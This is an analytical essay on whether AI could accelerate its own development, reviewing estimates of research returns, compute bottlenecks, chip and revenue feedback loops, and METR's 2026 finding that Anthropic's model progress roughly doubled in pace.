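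Computing power is a bigger problem for these estimates, because researchers in all of these fields had more of it every year and used it to try out more ideas. If the extra computing power accounted for half of the progress in computer vision, the researchers' own share of r would be 0.7, and a loop running on a fixed supply of chips would fade.

Eth and Davidson first estimated r for AI software at about 1 to 4. This range included an upward adjustment because better methods make models more capable as well as cheaper to train, and because improvements made after the main training run multiply the gains. They then lowered the range to about 0.5 to 2 to allow for fixed hardware, which would give researchers no new compute for experiments. Researchers would also have no new scales of hardware to explore, whereas past researchers could look for ideas that worked only at each new scale.

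Davidson and Tom Houlden made the adjustments explicit in a later Forethought paper, from August 2025:

| Step | r after the step |
|---|---|
| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes models more capable (×2) | 2.8 |
| Gains from fine-tuning, tools and prompting (×1.45) | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| No new hardware scales to explore (×9/16) | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse by 2030 (−0.5) | 1.2 |

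The result is close to the starting estimate, but only because large corrections cancel out. The factor of 2 is a compromise between estimates of about 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and about 2.5 from studies of human productivity. Without this factor, the final figure would be 0.6. The factor of 9/16 is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition took to double, 9 months and 16 months. Since the dividing line between compounding and fading is at 1, a mistake in almost any row could change the conclusion.

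Davidson and Houlden therefore use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with probability spread evenly on a log scale. About 58% of the probability lies above 1, which gives their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress would accelerate after full automation. That estimate reflects their judgement about how wide the range should be, so I read it as "about as likely as not".

### How large the burst could be

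Davidson and Houlden then simulated what would follow from the day a company replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast. The company would have 900 times as much research labour, but the systems would duplicate each other's efforts and share a fixed supply of chips for experiments. So the median assumption is that software progress becomes 8 times as fast, within a range of 2 to 32.

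The same two obstacles make the later acceleration weaker than in the simple formula. Each doubling takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, where p measures how much the pace responds to extra labour. With their median p of 0.3 and an r of 1.2, each doubling is only about 3% shorter than the last, compared with 11% in the simple formula.

They also assume that software can only get so good, and that r falls steadily to zero as it approaches that limit. They guess the limit is 6 to 16 factors of ten above the first fully automated systems. A human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10²⁴ operations, and they assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸, which leaves room for a 10,000-fold gain before AI learns as efficiently as people do. The rest of the range comes from guesses about how far human learning falls short of the best possible, for instance because people spend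 little of their lives studying any one subject.

The simulations gave a 57% chance that a year would bring at least three years' worth of AI progress at recent rates, and an 18% chance of at least ten years' worth. In these simulations, software accounts for half of past gains, so a year of overall progress counts as two years of software progress.

When every parameter is at its median, very little of this speed-up comes from compounding. The value of r falls to 1 a sixth of the way to the limit, when the pace is only about 16% higher than at the start, and the pace drops after that. Three years' worth of progress takes about ten months, compared with nine if the pace had stayed at eight times the old one. So near the medians, the result depends much more on the initial jump than on whether r is 1.2 or 0.9. The evidence for the jump is thin, and includes a survey of five researchers whose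 answers for overall AI progress ran from 2× to 20×. Compounding matters in the extreme outcomes, such as ten years of progress in one year, which need both a high r and a distant limit.

Davidson and Houlden ran a version that allows for the time it takes to train each new model. Developers use part of every gain to shorten training runs, but the results hardly change. Another weakness is that AI systems short of full automation may find many of the easy improvements first, leaving fewer for the burst. Davidson and Houlden modelled this too and kept their conclusion, but they call the whole exercise a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

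### The loop while people are still part of it

Full automation makes the mathematics simple, but no company has reached it. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Cunningham and his co-authors, covers the earlier stages. It examines when there would be a "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI capabilities grow faster and faster even if nobody adds researchers or chips.

Their basic tool is the elasticity, the percentage change in one thing when another rises by 1%. In the simplest model with AI in it, two loops affect algorithmic efficiency. Existing methods make new ones easier or harder to find, whoever is looking. Better methods also make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds more new methods, which they call the core feedback loop. Acceleration sustains itself if

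a + b × c > 1

- a is the percentage rise in yearly improvement when efficiency is 1% higher and the researchers and AI stay the same;
- b is the percentage rise in yearly improvement when AI is 1% more capable;
- c is the percentage rise in capability when efficiency is 1% higher.

The threshold is 1 because efficiency grows at a faster percentage rate only if the yearly improvement rises by a larger percentage than efficiency does. If a is 0.4 and b × c is 0.5, the sum is 0.9 and growth fades. If b × c is 0.7 instead, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates. Historical studies estimate that a is below 1 for AI and for other industries, so any acceleration has to come from the core loop.

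These numbers can change, and most of Cunningham and colleagues' analysis concerns why b or c might fall just as the loop starts. Agents may lack the judgement to do some of the research, so that people become the bottleneck. Data, or chips for training, inference and experiments, may run short. An acceleration can therefore start and then stop, which they call a growth spurt.

Progress can speed up briefly and then fade when AI improves only one of two processes that a model needs. Suppose each process takes half the compute. If agents cut the compute for one of them by a factor of a thousand, the total still falls by only about half, and further work on that process saves almost nothing. This is Amdahl's argument applied to compute instead of working time. Some processes also have little room for improvement. Code that already uses its chips at 50% of their capacity can at most double in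 speed.

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. Several researchers have said that agents so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. If so, a company that gets a new agent may see a rush of improvements followed by a lull, and observers could easily mistake the rush for the start of an intelligence explosion. Progress could continue if each new model reached higher branches than the last.

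Acceleration could also stay narrow, because the core loop needs only the abilities that improve algorithms. AI might then improve very quickly at programming, mathematics and the design of its own training, but slowly at work where success is hard to score. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than acceleration in all abilities. Narrow progress could still spread, for example if agents optimising benchmarks found a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

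More capable AI also brings in more revenue, which pays for chips and data that make AI more capable. In principle, these financial feedback loops can sustain an acceleration even if nobody finds a better algorithm. AI companies already invest in this way, mostly with investors' money. But the loops are limited by how fast companies can raise money and build, and the economists left them out of their calibration partly because they expect them to be slower.

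### Fifteen percent per point

To put numbers into the condition, Cunningham and colleagues rearranged it as a product:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

Under full automation, doubling efficiency doubles research effort, so the last two terms multiply to 1 and the condition reduces to r > 1. Until then, all three terms matter.

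They set the returns to research at 1 because algorithmic efficiency has tripled each year, according to Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate, while research staff and experiment compute have each also grown about threefold a year. For the third term they use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which rises by about 6.5 points when compute grows 2.7-fold. They assume that better algorithms raise the score just as extra compute does. The second term must then be at least 1 / 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must make AI research about 15% more productive.

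Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and if each point raises research effort by 15%, those 4.5 points double it. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would be at the threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual figure appears to be lower. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. Cunningham and colleagues assume that AI gave researchers no clear uplift at that time. More recently, Anthropic staff put their uplift at about 4× in a survey for the Claude Mythos Preview safety report. A factor of 4 over 16 points works out to 9% a point, and since the 4× is very probably an overestimate, the true figure is likely lower still. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loop is not yet strong enough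 to sustain an acceleration but seems to be getting stronger.

That conclusion depends on the returns to research as much as on the uplift. Their own data table also lists Epoch AI's newer estimate that efficiency improves 10× a year. The table below gives the product of the three terms for different rates, assuming research effort grows threefold a year. It uses an uplift of 2× as well as 4×, because Thomas Kwa argues in METR's *Notes* that Anthropic's figures for merged code imply at least 2×.

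| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Product with 4× uplift | Product with 2× uplift |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.56 | 0.28 |
| 6× | 0.92 | 0.46 |
| 10× | 1.18 | 0.59 |

With a 10× yearly gain and the full 4× uplift, the loop would already be above the threshold. I doubt both figures are right. Uplift on a person's own tasks also overstates the gain in research as a whole, which also needs experiments. And research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would mean lower returns. But the table shows how much the answer "not yet" depends on choosing the 2024 estimate. In a July 2026 METR note on the paper, Whitfill and Cunningham call the calibration very loose and a first draft. They don't find the evidence for any bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

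A loop below the threshold still amplifies progress, as a k below 1 does in Yudkowsky's reactor. At a strength of 0.56, the feedback eventually multiplies the effect of any outside push by 1 / (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, on a logarithmic scale. If a company permanently doubled its human research effort, efficiency would end up nearly five times as high as it would otherwise have been, compared with twice as high without the loop. Progress can therefore speed up noticeably while human effort and chips still determine its pace. METR's finding about Anthropic, published in November, two months after the latest version of the paper, is compatible with such a loop.

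Uplift may also have grown faster recently than the 9% average. If it had reached only 2× after the first 12 of the 16 points and then doubled over the last four, each of those four would have added about 19%, which is above the threshold. Nobody has measured uplift model by model in a way that would show this, but there are signs of strengthening. In Anthropic's comparison of decisions about AI research, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, against 50% for the Claude models of 2025. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

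That share offers another way to estimate the missing term, the response of research effort to capability. If a company spends its money sensibly, this response equals the share of its research budget spent on running AI, multiplied by a measure of how much a better model is worth compared with more copies of the old one. Cunningham and colleagues derive 0.15 to 0.3 for that measure from studies that are several years old. To reach the threshold of 0.15, a company would have to spend between half and all of its research budget on running AI agents. No company has published its share, and a hundredfold rise from a tiny starting point may still leave it small.

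The companies already have, or could easily collect, most of the missing figures. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of recent models and a breakdown of research spending by staff, experiments, data and AI agents. They also propose a cheap survey in which research managers would estimate how much more progress they'd make if they doubled only their researchers, only their chips, or both.

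## Whether limited computing power would hold the loop back

An AI company that doubled its researchers but kept the same chips would probably get less than twice as much research done. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and the new staff would have to share it with the old. Automation could cause the same problem on a much larger scale. A company might multiply its research labour a thousandfold by running AI agents, while the computing power for experiments stayed the same, or even shrank because the agents need chips too.

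Experiments already take up most of the computing power in AI development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Chinese companies seem to divide their compute similarly.

### How well labour can replace chips

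More researchers can partly make up for a shortage of chips, for example by planning each experiment more carefully. Economists measure how far this works with the elasticity of substitution, σ. It appears in a standard formula for combining two inputs:

F = (γ · K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) · L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

F is effective research effort, K is experiment compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1 − γ), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case.

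Suppose labour grows from 1 to 10, compute stays at 1, and the two have equal weights. If σ is 0.5, the exponent (σ − 1)/σ is −1, so effort is 1 / (0.5 + 0.5/10), or about 1.8. With unlimited labour the second term disappears and effort is 1 / 0.5 = 2, so research could go at most twice as fast, however many agents were added.

| Elasticity (σ) | Effort with 10× labour | Effort with 1,000× labour | Ceiling |
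|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6× | 330× | none |
| 1 | 3.2× | 32× | none |
| 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| 0.7 | 2.4× | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

Below an elasticity of 1, there is always a ceiling on research speed. Automation can speed up research until it nears that ceiling, but progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, identify one exception, in which each discovery makes the next so much easier that progress would explode even with a constant number of human researchers, but they consider this fairly implausible.

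At an elasticity of exactly 1, fixed compute imposes no ceiling but still weakens the loop. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that AI companies spend about two-thirds of their research money on compute. If spending reflects how much each input contributes, doubling labour alone produces only a third as many doublings of research effort as doubling both. The returns to research, r, would then have to exceed 3, rather than 1, for progress to compound. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models all fall below 1 after this correction. Whether the loop compounds can therefore depend on the size of the correction, and Davidson and Houlden made a smaller one, lowering r from 4 to 3 to allow for experiment compute that stops growing.

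### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices AI companies have made. When compute gets cheaper relative to wages, a company will use more compute per researcher, and σ measures how much more:

log(compute per researcher) = constant + σ × log(wage / price of compute)

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ, which measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other, using data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Their estimate was 2.58, which would mean that labour replaces compute easily. If compute halves in price while wages stay the same, a company with σ = 2.58 will use six times as much compute per researcher. With σ = 0.5, it will use only 1.4 times as much, because extra compute is of little use without extra people.

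They then changed what counts as the second input. As models grow, researchers may need larger experiments to find out what works, so Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the size of its largest models:

near-frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

The factor x accounts for learning from smaller tests. If a company can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, research requires researchers and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra agents achieve nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

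The two answers differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, while the largest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment near their size became more expensive. Over the same period, companies shifted their spending from staff towards compute. If they were buying raw compute, they bought far more of something that had become cheaper, which suggests that it could replace labour. If they were buying near-frontier experiments, they spent more on something that had become more expensive, presumably because staff could not replace it.

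Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they used a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI in the same year implies that it spent nine times as much on research compute as on training, though the two may define research differently. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

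The assumption weakens the second estimate most. A constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and Whitfill and Wu warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. Nearly the same quantity also appears on both sides of the equation, because they calculated research compute from training compute and then used training compute to explain it, which alone pushes σ towards zero.

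The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu adjusted the price of compute to reflect that better algorithms get more out of each calculation. An elasticity of 0.89 implies a ceiling, but with equal weights research could still go roughly 300 times faster before reaching it. Early in an acceleration, how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, describes their findings as inconclusive.

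### Whether the experiments have to be large

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who worked at Epoch AI before founding the automation company Mechanize, do not find an intelligence explosion plausible. They still expect AI to make the economy double every year or two, according to the description of their podcast interview *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*.

An Epoch AI post argued that limited computing power would hold the loop back. It used an estimate from American manufacturing, where one study put the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital at 0.7. At that value, research could speed up at most five or six times without more chips. The post concluded that a software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had improved tenfold, but acknowledged that nobody had a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research.

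Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factories are a poor guide to AI research. Factory studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, while automation could change the ratio in AI research by a factor of thousands. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher. Longer-run studies also tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise their work around whatever they have most of.

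Davidson thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 times today's speed or higher. He bases this partly on conversations with researchers about what they could do with unlimited labour, and considers a ceiling below 10 times implausible. But he admits that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling. Nobody has seen a company with unlimited research labour, so the conversations with researchers are weak evidence.

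The sceptics' better argument, which is specific to AI, is that a method that works in a small model may fail in a large one. Henry Josephson, a research manager at the University of Chicago, argued in a guest post for Epoch AI that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and confirm. If so, a company would need large experiments to make its most important discoveries.

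Davidson's main answer is that agents could learn more from smaller experiments. A company with enough computing power for 100 tests at 1% of full size could instead run 10,000 tests at 0.01%. The evidence so far is mixed on whether small results carry over to larger scales. Khatri and colleagues could predict a long reinforcement-learning run from its first half, but the method that Anthropic's alignment agents found on small models brought no clear gain on a large one. For Davidson's answer to work, agents would have to become much better at judging which small results will hold at full size.

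To keep escaping the bottleneck, a company's agents would also have to learn from ever smaller tests as the research gets harder. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, a permanently higher x lets a company run more useful experiments but doesn't remove the ceiling. A company that learns to work with tests a tenth of the size can run ten times as many, but it gets that gain only once.

Choosing experiments better has a similar limit. If nine out of ten experiments lead nowhere, perfect foresight would produce at most ten times as many useful ones. Agents could also stop failing runs early, which would free chips for other tests. These decisions need research judgement, the skill OpenAI's staff found weakest in their agents. Still, a tenfold gain would be very large, and a company could combine it with smaller tests.

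More efficient algorithms could ease the compute limit repeatedly. If a discovery halves the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability, as well as more agents. If every such gain doubled both experiments and agents, the elasticity of substitution between them would no longer matter, because labour would not have to replace a fixed input. Progress would then compound if the returns to research were high enough.

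Sceptics can answer that researchers want to improve the newest model, not last year's. A company that uses each gain to train a more capable model also has to test ideas on more capable models, so it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before. It could instead keep its test models small and run more experiments, but that helps only if the results still apply to the newest model.

Davidson also argues from history that near-frontier experiments can't be essential. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments near that size, yet design kept improving. Recently, training runs have grown about 5× a year and the supply of chips about 3.3×, so the number of full-size runs that all the world's chips could support falls by about a third each year.

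This is fair evidence against a fixed recipe, but it doesn't show that experiments are easy to replace. AI companies own a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of large experiments at the leading companies may not have fallen. They have also hired many more researchers. If Gundlach and colleagues are right that most of the measured gain from design appeared only as training runs grew, progress continued partly because compute kept growing.

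Davidson put the chance of a software intelligence explosion despite these bottlenecks at 10–40%, where an explosion means at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware. Tadepalli's more recent simulations, which used a less demanding definition, produced a self-sustaining acceleration in 49% of cases. But Tadepalli modeled only the compute that runs AI researchers and deliberately left out the compute they need for experiments. A serious shortage of experiment compute would make the true chance lower than 49%.

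Current speed-ups can't settle the dispute, because the curves differ noticeably only when labour grows a lot. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that making researchers 1.6 times as productive makes AI progress about 1.2 times as fast, since progress also needs compute. For the same gain, with equal weights on labour and compute, the formula gives 1.23 at an elasticity of 0.5 and 1.29 at 2.58. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish between these figures.

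An experiment could give better evidence. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and comparing how much they discover. A company could also vary the number of AI agents on each team, which would be cheaper than varying the number of people and would test much larger increases in labour. Either experiment could still miss the most important effect, because testing whether a method works at frontier scale takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford.

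### Better chips, and more of them

Even if compute puts a hard limit on research speed, a company can raise that limit by getting more chips. At an elasticity of 0.5, research on a fixed supply of chips can at most double in speed, but having 3.3 times as many chips multiplies that maximum by 3.3. A shortage of compute would therefore tie AI progress to the growth of computing power rather than stop it. AI might also speed up that growth, and Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes three loops by what AI improves.

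| Loop | What AI improves | What each round has to wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Algorithms, data and training methods | Experiments and training runs, often weeks or months |
| Chip design | The computing power of each chip | Design, test production and mass production, often more than a year |
| Chip production | The number of chips | New factories, machines and power supplies, usually several years |

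Estimates of r are several times higher for chips than for AI software. If AI could do the work of chip designers, the chip-design loop could therefore keep going even if new ideas became much harder to find. It could still run into bottlenecks, because engineers have to manufacture and test new designs, and chips have physical limits.

The delay would be the larger problem at first. New software can run on every chip a company owns as soon as it is ready, but a better chip design does nothing for the chips already in use. But the design would spread fairly quickly once factories were producing it. When the world's computing capacity grows 3.3-fold in a year, about 70% of the capacity at the end of the year is new. Suppose a new design doubles the power of every chip made during that year, and factories make as many chips as they would have anyway. Total capacity would then grow 5.6-fold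 instead of 3.3-fold, to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been.

The production loop is slower still. AI would have to help build chip factories, the specialised machines inside them, and the power plants and data centres that the chips need. Agents that work only on computers could improve plans and run factories more efficiently, but people or robots would have to do the construction. However, more chips help with every shortage at once, because a company can use them for training, experiments and running agents. They also let it use methods that help only in very large models.

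Progress in one loop can speed up another. A short burst of software progress might produce AI that is much better at designing chips, and the new chips would later raise the limit on software research. To outsiders, this could look like a burst, a lull of a year or two, and then another burst. Progress could therefore accelerate again after a software loop fades, but people would have more time to react.

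### Money and the supply of chips

Better AI already earns companies money to buy more chips, so they don't have to wait for AI to improve chip-making. In the model in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, this financial loop can accelerate by itself if spending 1% more on training compute and data raises a company's future budget by more than 1%.

Revenue has grown fast enough to make this worth taking seriously. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, not counting Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing 8-fold a year in early 2026. The growth rate rose partly because Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- to fourfold, made up a larger share of the total each year. Total growth can therefore speed up even if neither company grows any faster. The loop also still depends on investors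 and could weaken quickly if they lost confidence.

More money buys proportionally more chips only if the price stays the same. The price of renting computing power used to fall about 30% a year, but Todd found that it had risen 30% in four months by the spring of 2026. That is a short period, and the rise may have been a temporary response to new coding agents. If it continues, companies will spend part of their extra revenue bidding up the price of chips that factories would have made anyway. One company could still get more chips by outbidding others, but the industry would have to wait for new factories.

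To run, an AI chip also needs fast memory, space in a data centre and electricity, and more of one can do little to make up for a lack of another (the elasticity of substitution between them is close to zero). AI that designed much better processors would achieve little if memory makers couldn't keep up or there wasn't enough power to run the finished chips.

Some of these limits are political. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites figures from The Economist showing that developers cancelled at least 20 data-centre projects in the United States after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, they cancelled projects worth $85 billion. Better AI can't make a town approve a data centre faster, though it could help engineers design one that uses less power and water.

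Successful automation could make experiments more expensive. Todd estimates that an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, rents for about $2 an hour and can run about ten AI workers at the level of GPT-5. If AI could fully replace a remote office worker, he expects the chip's rental price could rise towards $50 an hour, a typical American white-collar wage. A research team with a fixed budget could then rent only a twenty-fifth as many chips. A company that owns its chips would face a similar cost, because it couldn't sell customers the chip time it used for experiments.

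## How much AI is already speeding up AI development

In October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, according to METR, which studied the company from the inside for eleven weeks. METR's finding is the best outside evidence so far that AI is speeding up its own development. The figure measures acceleration, which is how many times faster the models improve. Uplift, which is how many times faster researchers work with AI than without it, is usually larger because faster researchers still have to share chips and wait for training runs.

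### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models, and worked on it from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on training compute, headcount and AI use. METR also held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic staff. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use AI models for free, mostly to analyse the data.

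*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR neither asked for nor received the unreleased models, so it had to take their scores from Anthropic. METR then submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The published version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), marks where its conclusions depend on evidence METR can't show. Much of the withheld evidence had several plausible readings, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it, so someone with the full text might still be unable to settle the matter.

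Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. He also said that many of METR's conclusions match his own, and promised a report with Anthropic's analysis of its pace "in the coming weeks".

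METR's team initially thought a large acceleration would be surprising, so it doesn't seem to have been looking for a doubling. The team reasoned that returns to research diminish and progress depends partly on compute, so other inputs would have to grow enormously to make up for both, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of METR's summary. Most of the team, but not all, changed their minds after seeing the internal evidence.

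### Where the 1.9 comes from

METR's main measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR dated each model by when most Anthropic employees could first use it, so it could include models the public has never seen. Three of these, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

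METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumptions behind the index. Different assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well, as Brinsa notes, so the data alone can't rule out a speed-up of only 10%.

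One of those assumptions is about how difficulty is spread across the tasks. Suppose a new model solves 80% of a set of tasks and its predecessor solved 60%. The new model's gain in points depends on how much harder the extra tasks are than the ones its predecessor solved, and nobody can measure that directly. Elo ratings in chess have the same problem.

| Estimate | Times the earlier pace |
|---|---|
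| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| AECI, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Anthropic's safety report for Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Anthropic's safety report for Opus 5.5 | at least 1.5 |

The figure drops from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models, which suggests that the baseline matters. Bot Mutiny gives METR's two explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so that their scores are a poor guide to its real pace. METR also says Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow for some other reason. If the baseline should have been 25% higher, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

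Anthropic's own estimates have risen towards METR's. The estimate in its Haiku 5.5 safety report was lower mainly because it left out the newest unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, its central estimate was just below two, and METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR judged that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration at the time, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the early warning threshold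 in the company's safety policy.

### A jump or a steeper slope

Claude Mythos Preview scored much higher than the models before it, and one big jump can look like faster progress. Suppose Anthropic's scores had been rising 15 points a year, and a single unusually large model added an extra 7. Scores would rise 22 points that year, nearly 1.5 times the old rate, even though the pace before and after the jump was the same.

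Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considers this explanation. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus series. If Mythos Preview took more training compute than the trend would predict, progress might return to a slower pace with later models.

The newest internal models' scores kept rising quickly after Mythos Preview, which suggests that the acceleration was more than a one-time jump. Someone looking only at the public models could still argue for a single jump, but in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi thinks the internal models make that argument untenable. METR also says it is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to explain the acceleration.

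A jump and a steeper slope can occur together. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a pseudonymous user of the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph with Claude's help. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one fitted quite well. Allowing ten weeks for the new model to affect research raised the slope to 1.69 times the old one. dprkay guesses that the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and reached twice the old one only recently. The exercise is informal and uses a handful of points with large error bars, and dprkay says the whole pattern may be noise. Still, the same points easily fit a smaller acceleration than METR's.

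Anthropic's next few models will help show whether the jump explains most of the gain. If it does, their scores should flatten over time, whereas a lasting change would keep them on the steeper line.

### Tests with clear answers

METR limits its conclusion to "well-specified tasks", meaning those that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR is concerned progress on "messy" tasks, which are harder to define, may not have sped up as much. An index of tasks that can be graded this way may measure the abilities that reinforcement learning improves most easily.

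Anthropic may also prepare its models more thoroughly for its own internal tests than for public ones. According to Forecasting AI Futures, Ramez Naam tried to deal with this by using Claude Opus to convert Mythos Preview's internal score to Epoch AI's public scale. Naam had also argued that benchmarks overstate by a factor of about 33 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents can do.

A gap of that kind means the estimated acceleration is too high only if the gap has widened. If benchmarks overstated real ability 33-fold a year ago and still do, real ability has grown just as fast as the benchmarks suggest. Training aimed more and more at checkable tasks could have widened the gap, but Naam's single comparison between benchmarks and real work can't show whether it did. That would require repeating the comparison with older models.

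METR also gives reasons why it may have underestimated the acceleration. The practical effects of Anthropic's models have sometimes grown faster than their index scores, and some growth rates rose further in recent months. For recursive self-improvement, the messy tasks involved in AI research also matter more than messy tasks in general. An AI that improves quickly at writing training code and slowly at writing novels could still speed up its own development. But its research judgement would have to improve too, and Anthropic's index probably measures that poorly.

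### How much of the speed-up is due to AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the overall pace has doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate. METR calls this share substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about it. METR's main reasons are redacted.

It is hard to tell how much AI contributed to the faster pace that began in late 2025, because METR thinks factors other than AI played a large role at that time. By dprkay's count, two of the eleven researchers METR quotes mentioned hiring, and one of them thought it was the biggest factor. Another researcher preferred an explanation that Anthropic redacted, described only as a non-AI factor. The case that AI is speeding up the work rests more on the period since then, when the pace has stayed high. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments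 because an idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them.

According to METR, people still do the research with AI's help, though staff described early signs of AI working more autonomously in some parts of model training.

Dean Ball's objection in Hyperdimensional concerns the growth of inference compute, which he says is used for software engineering, designing experiments, producing synthetic data and analysing results. He also describes the doubts of David Holtz at OpenAI and Seb Krier at Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. Between them, they objected that the redactions leave METR's public case without enough empirical rigour, and that spending on compute, which is growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities, seems to be driving the progress.

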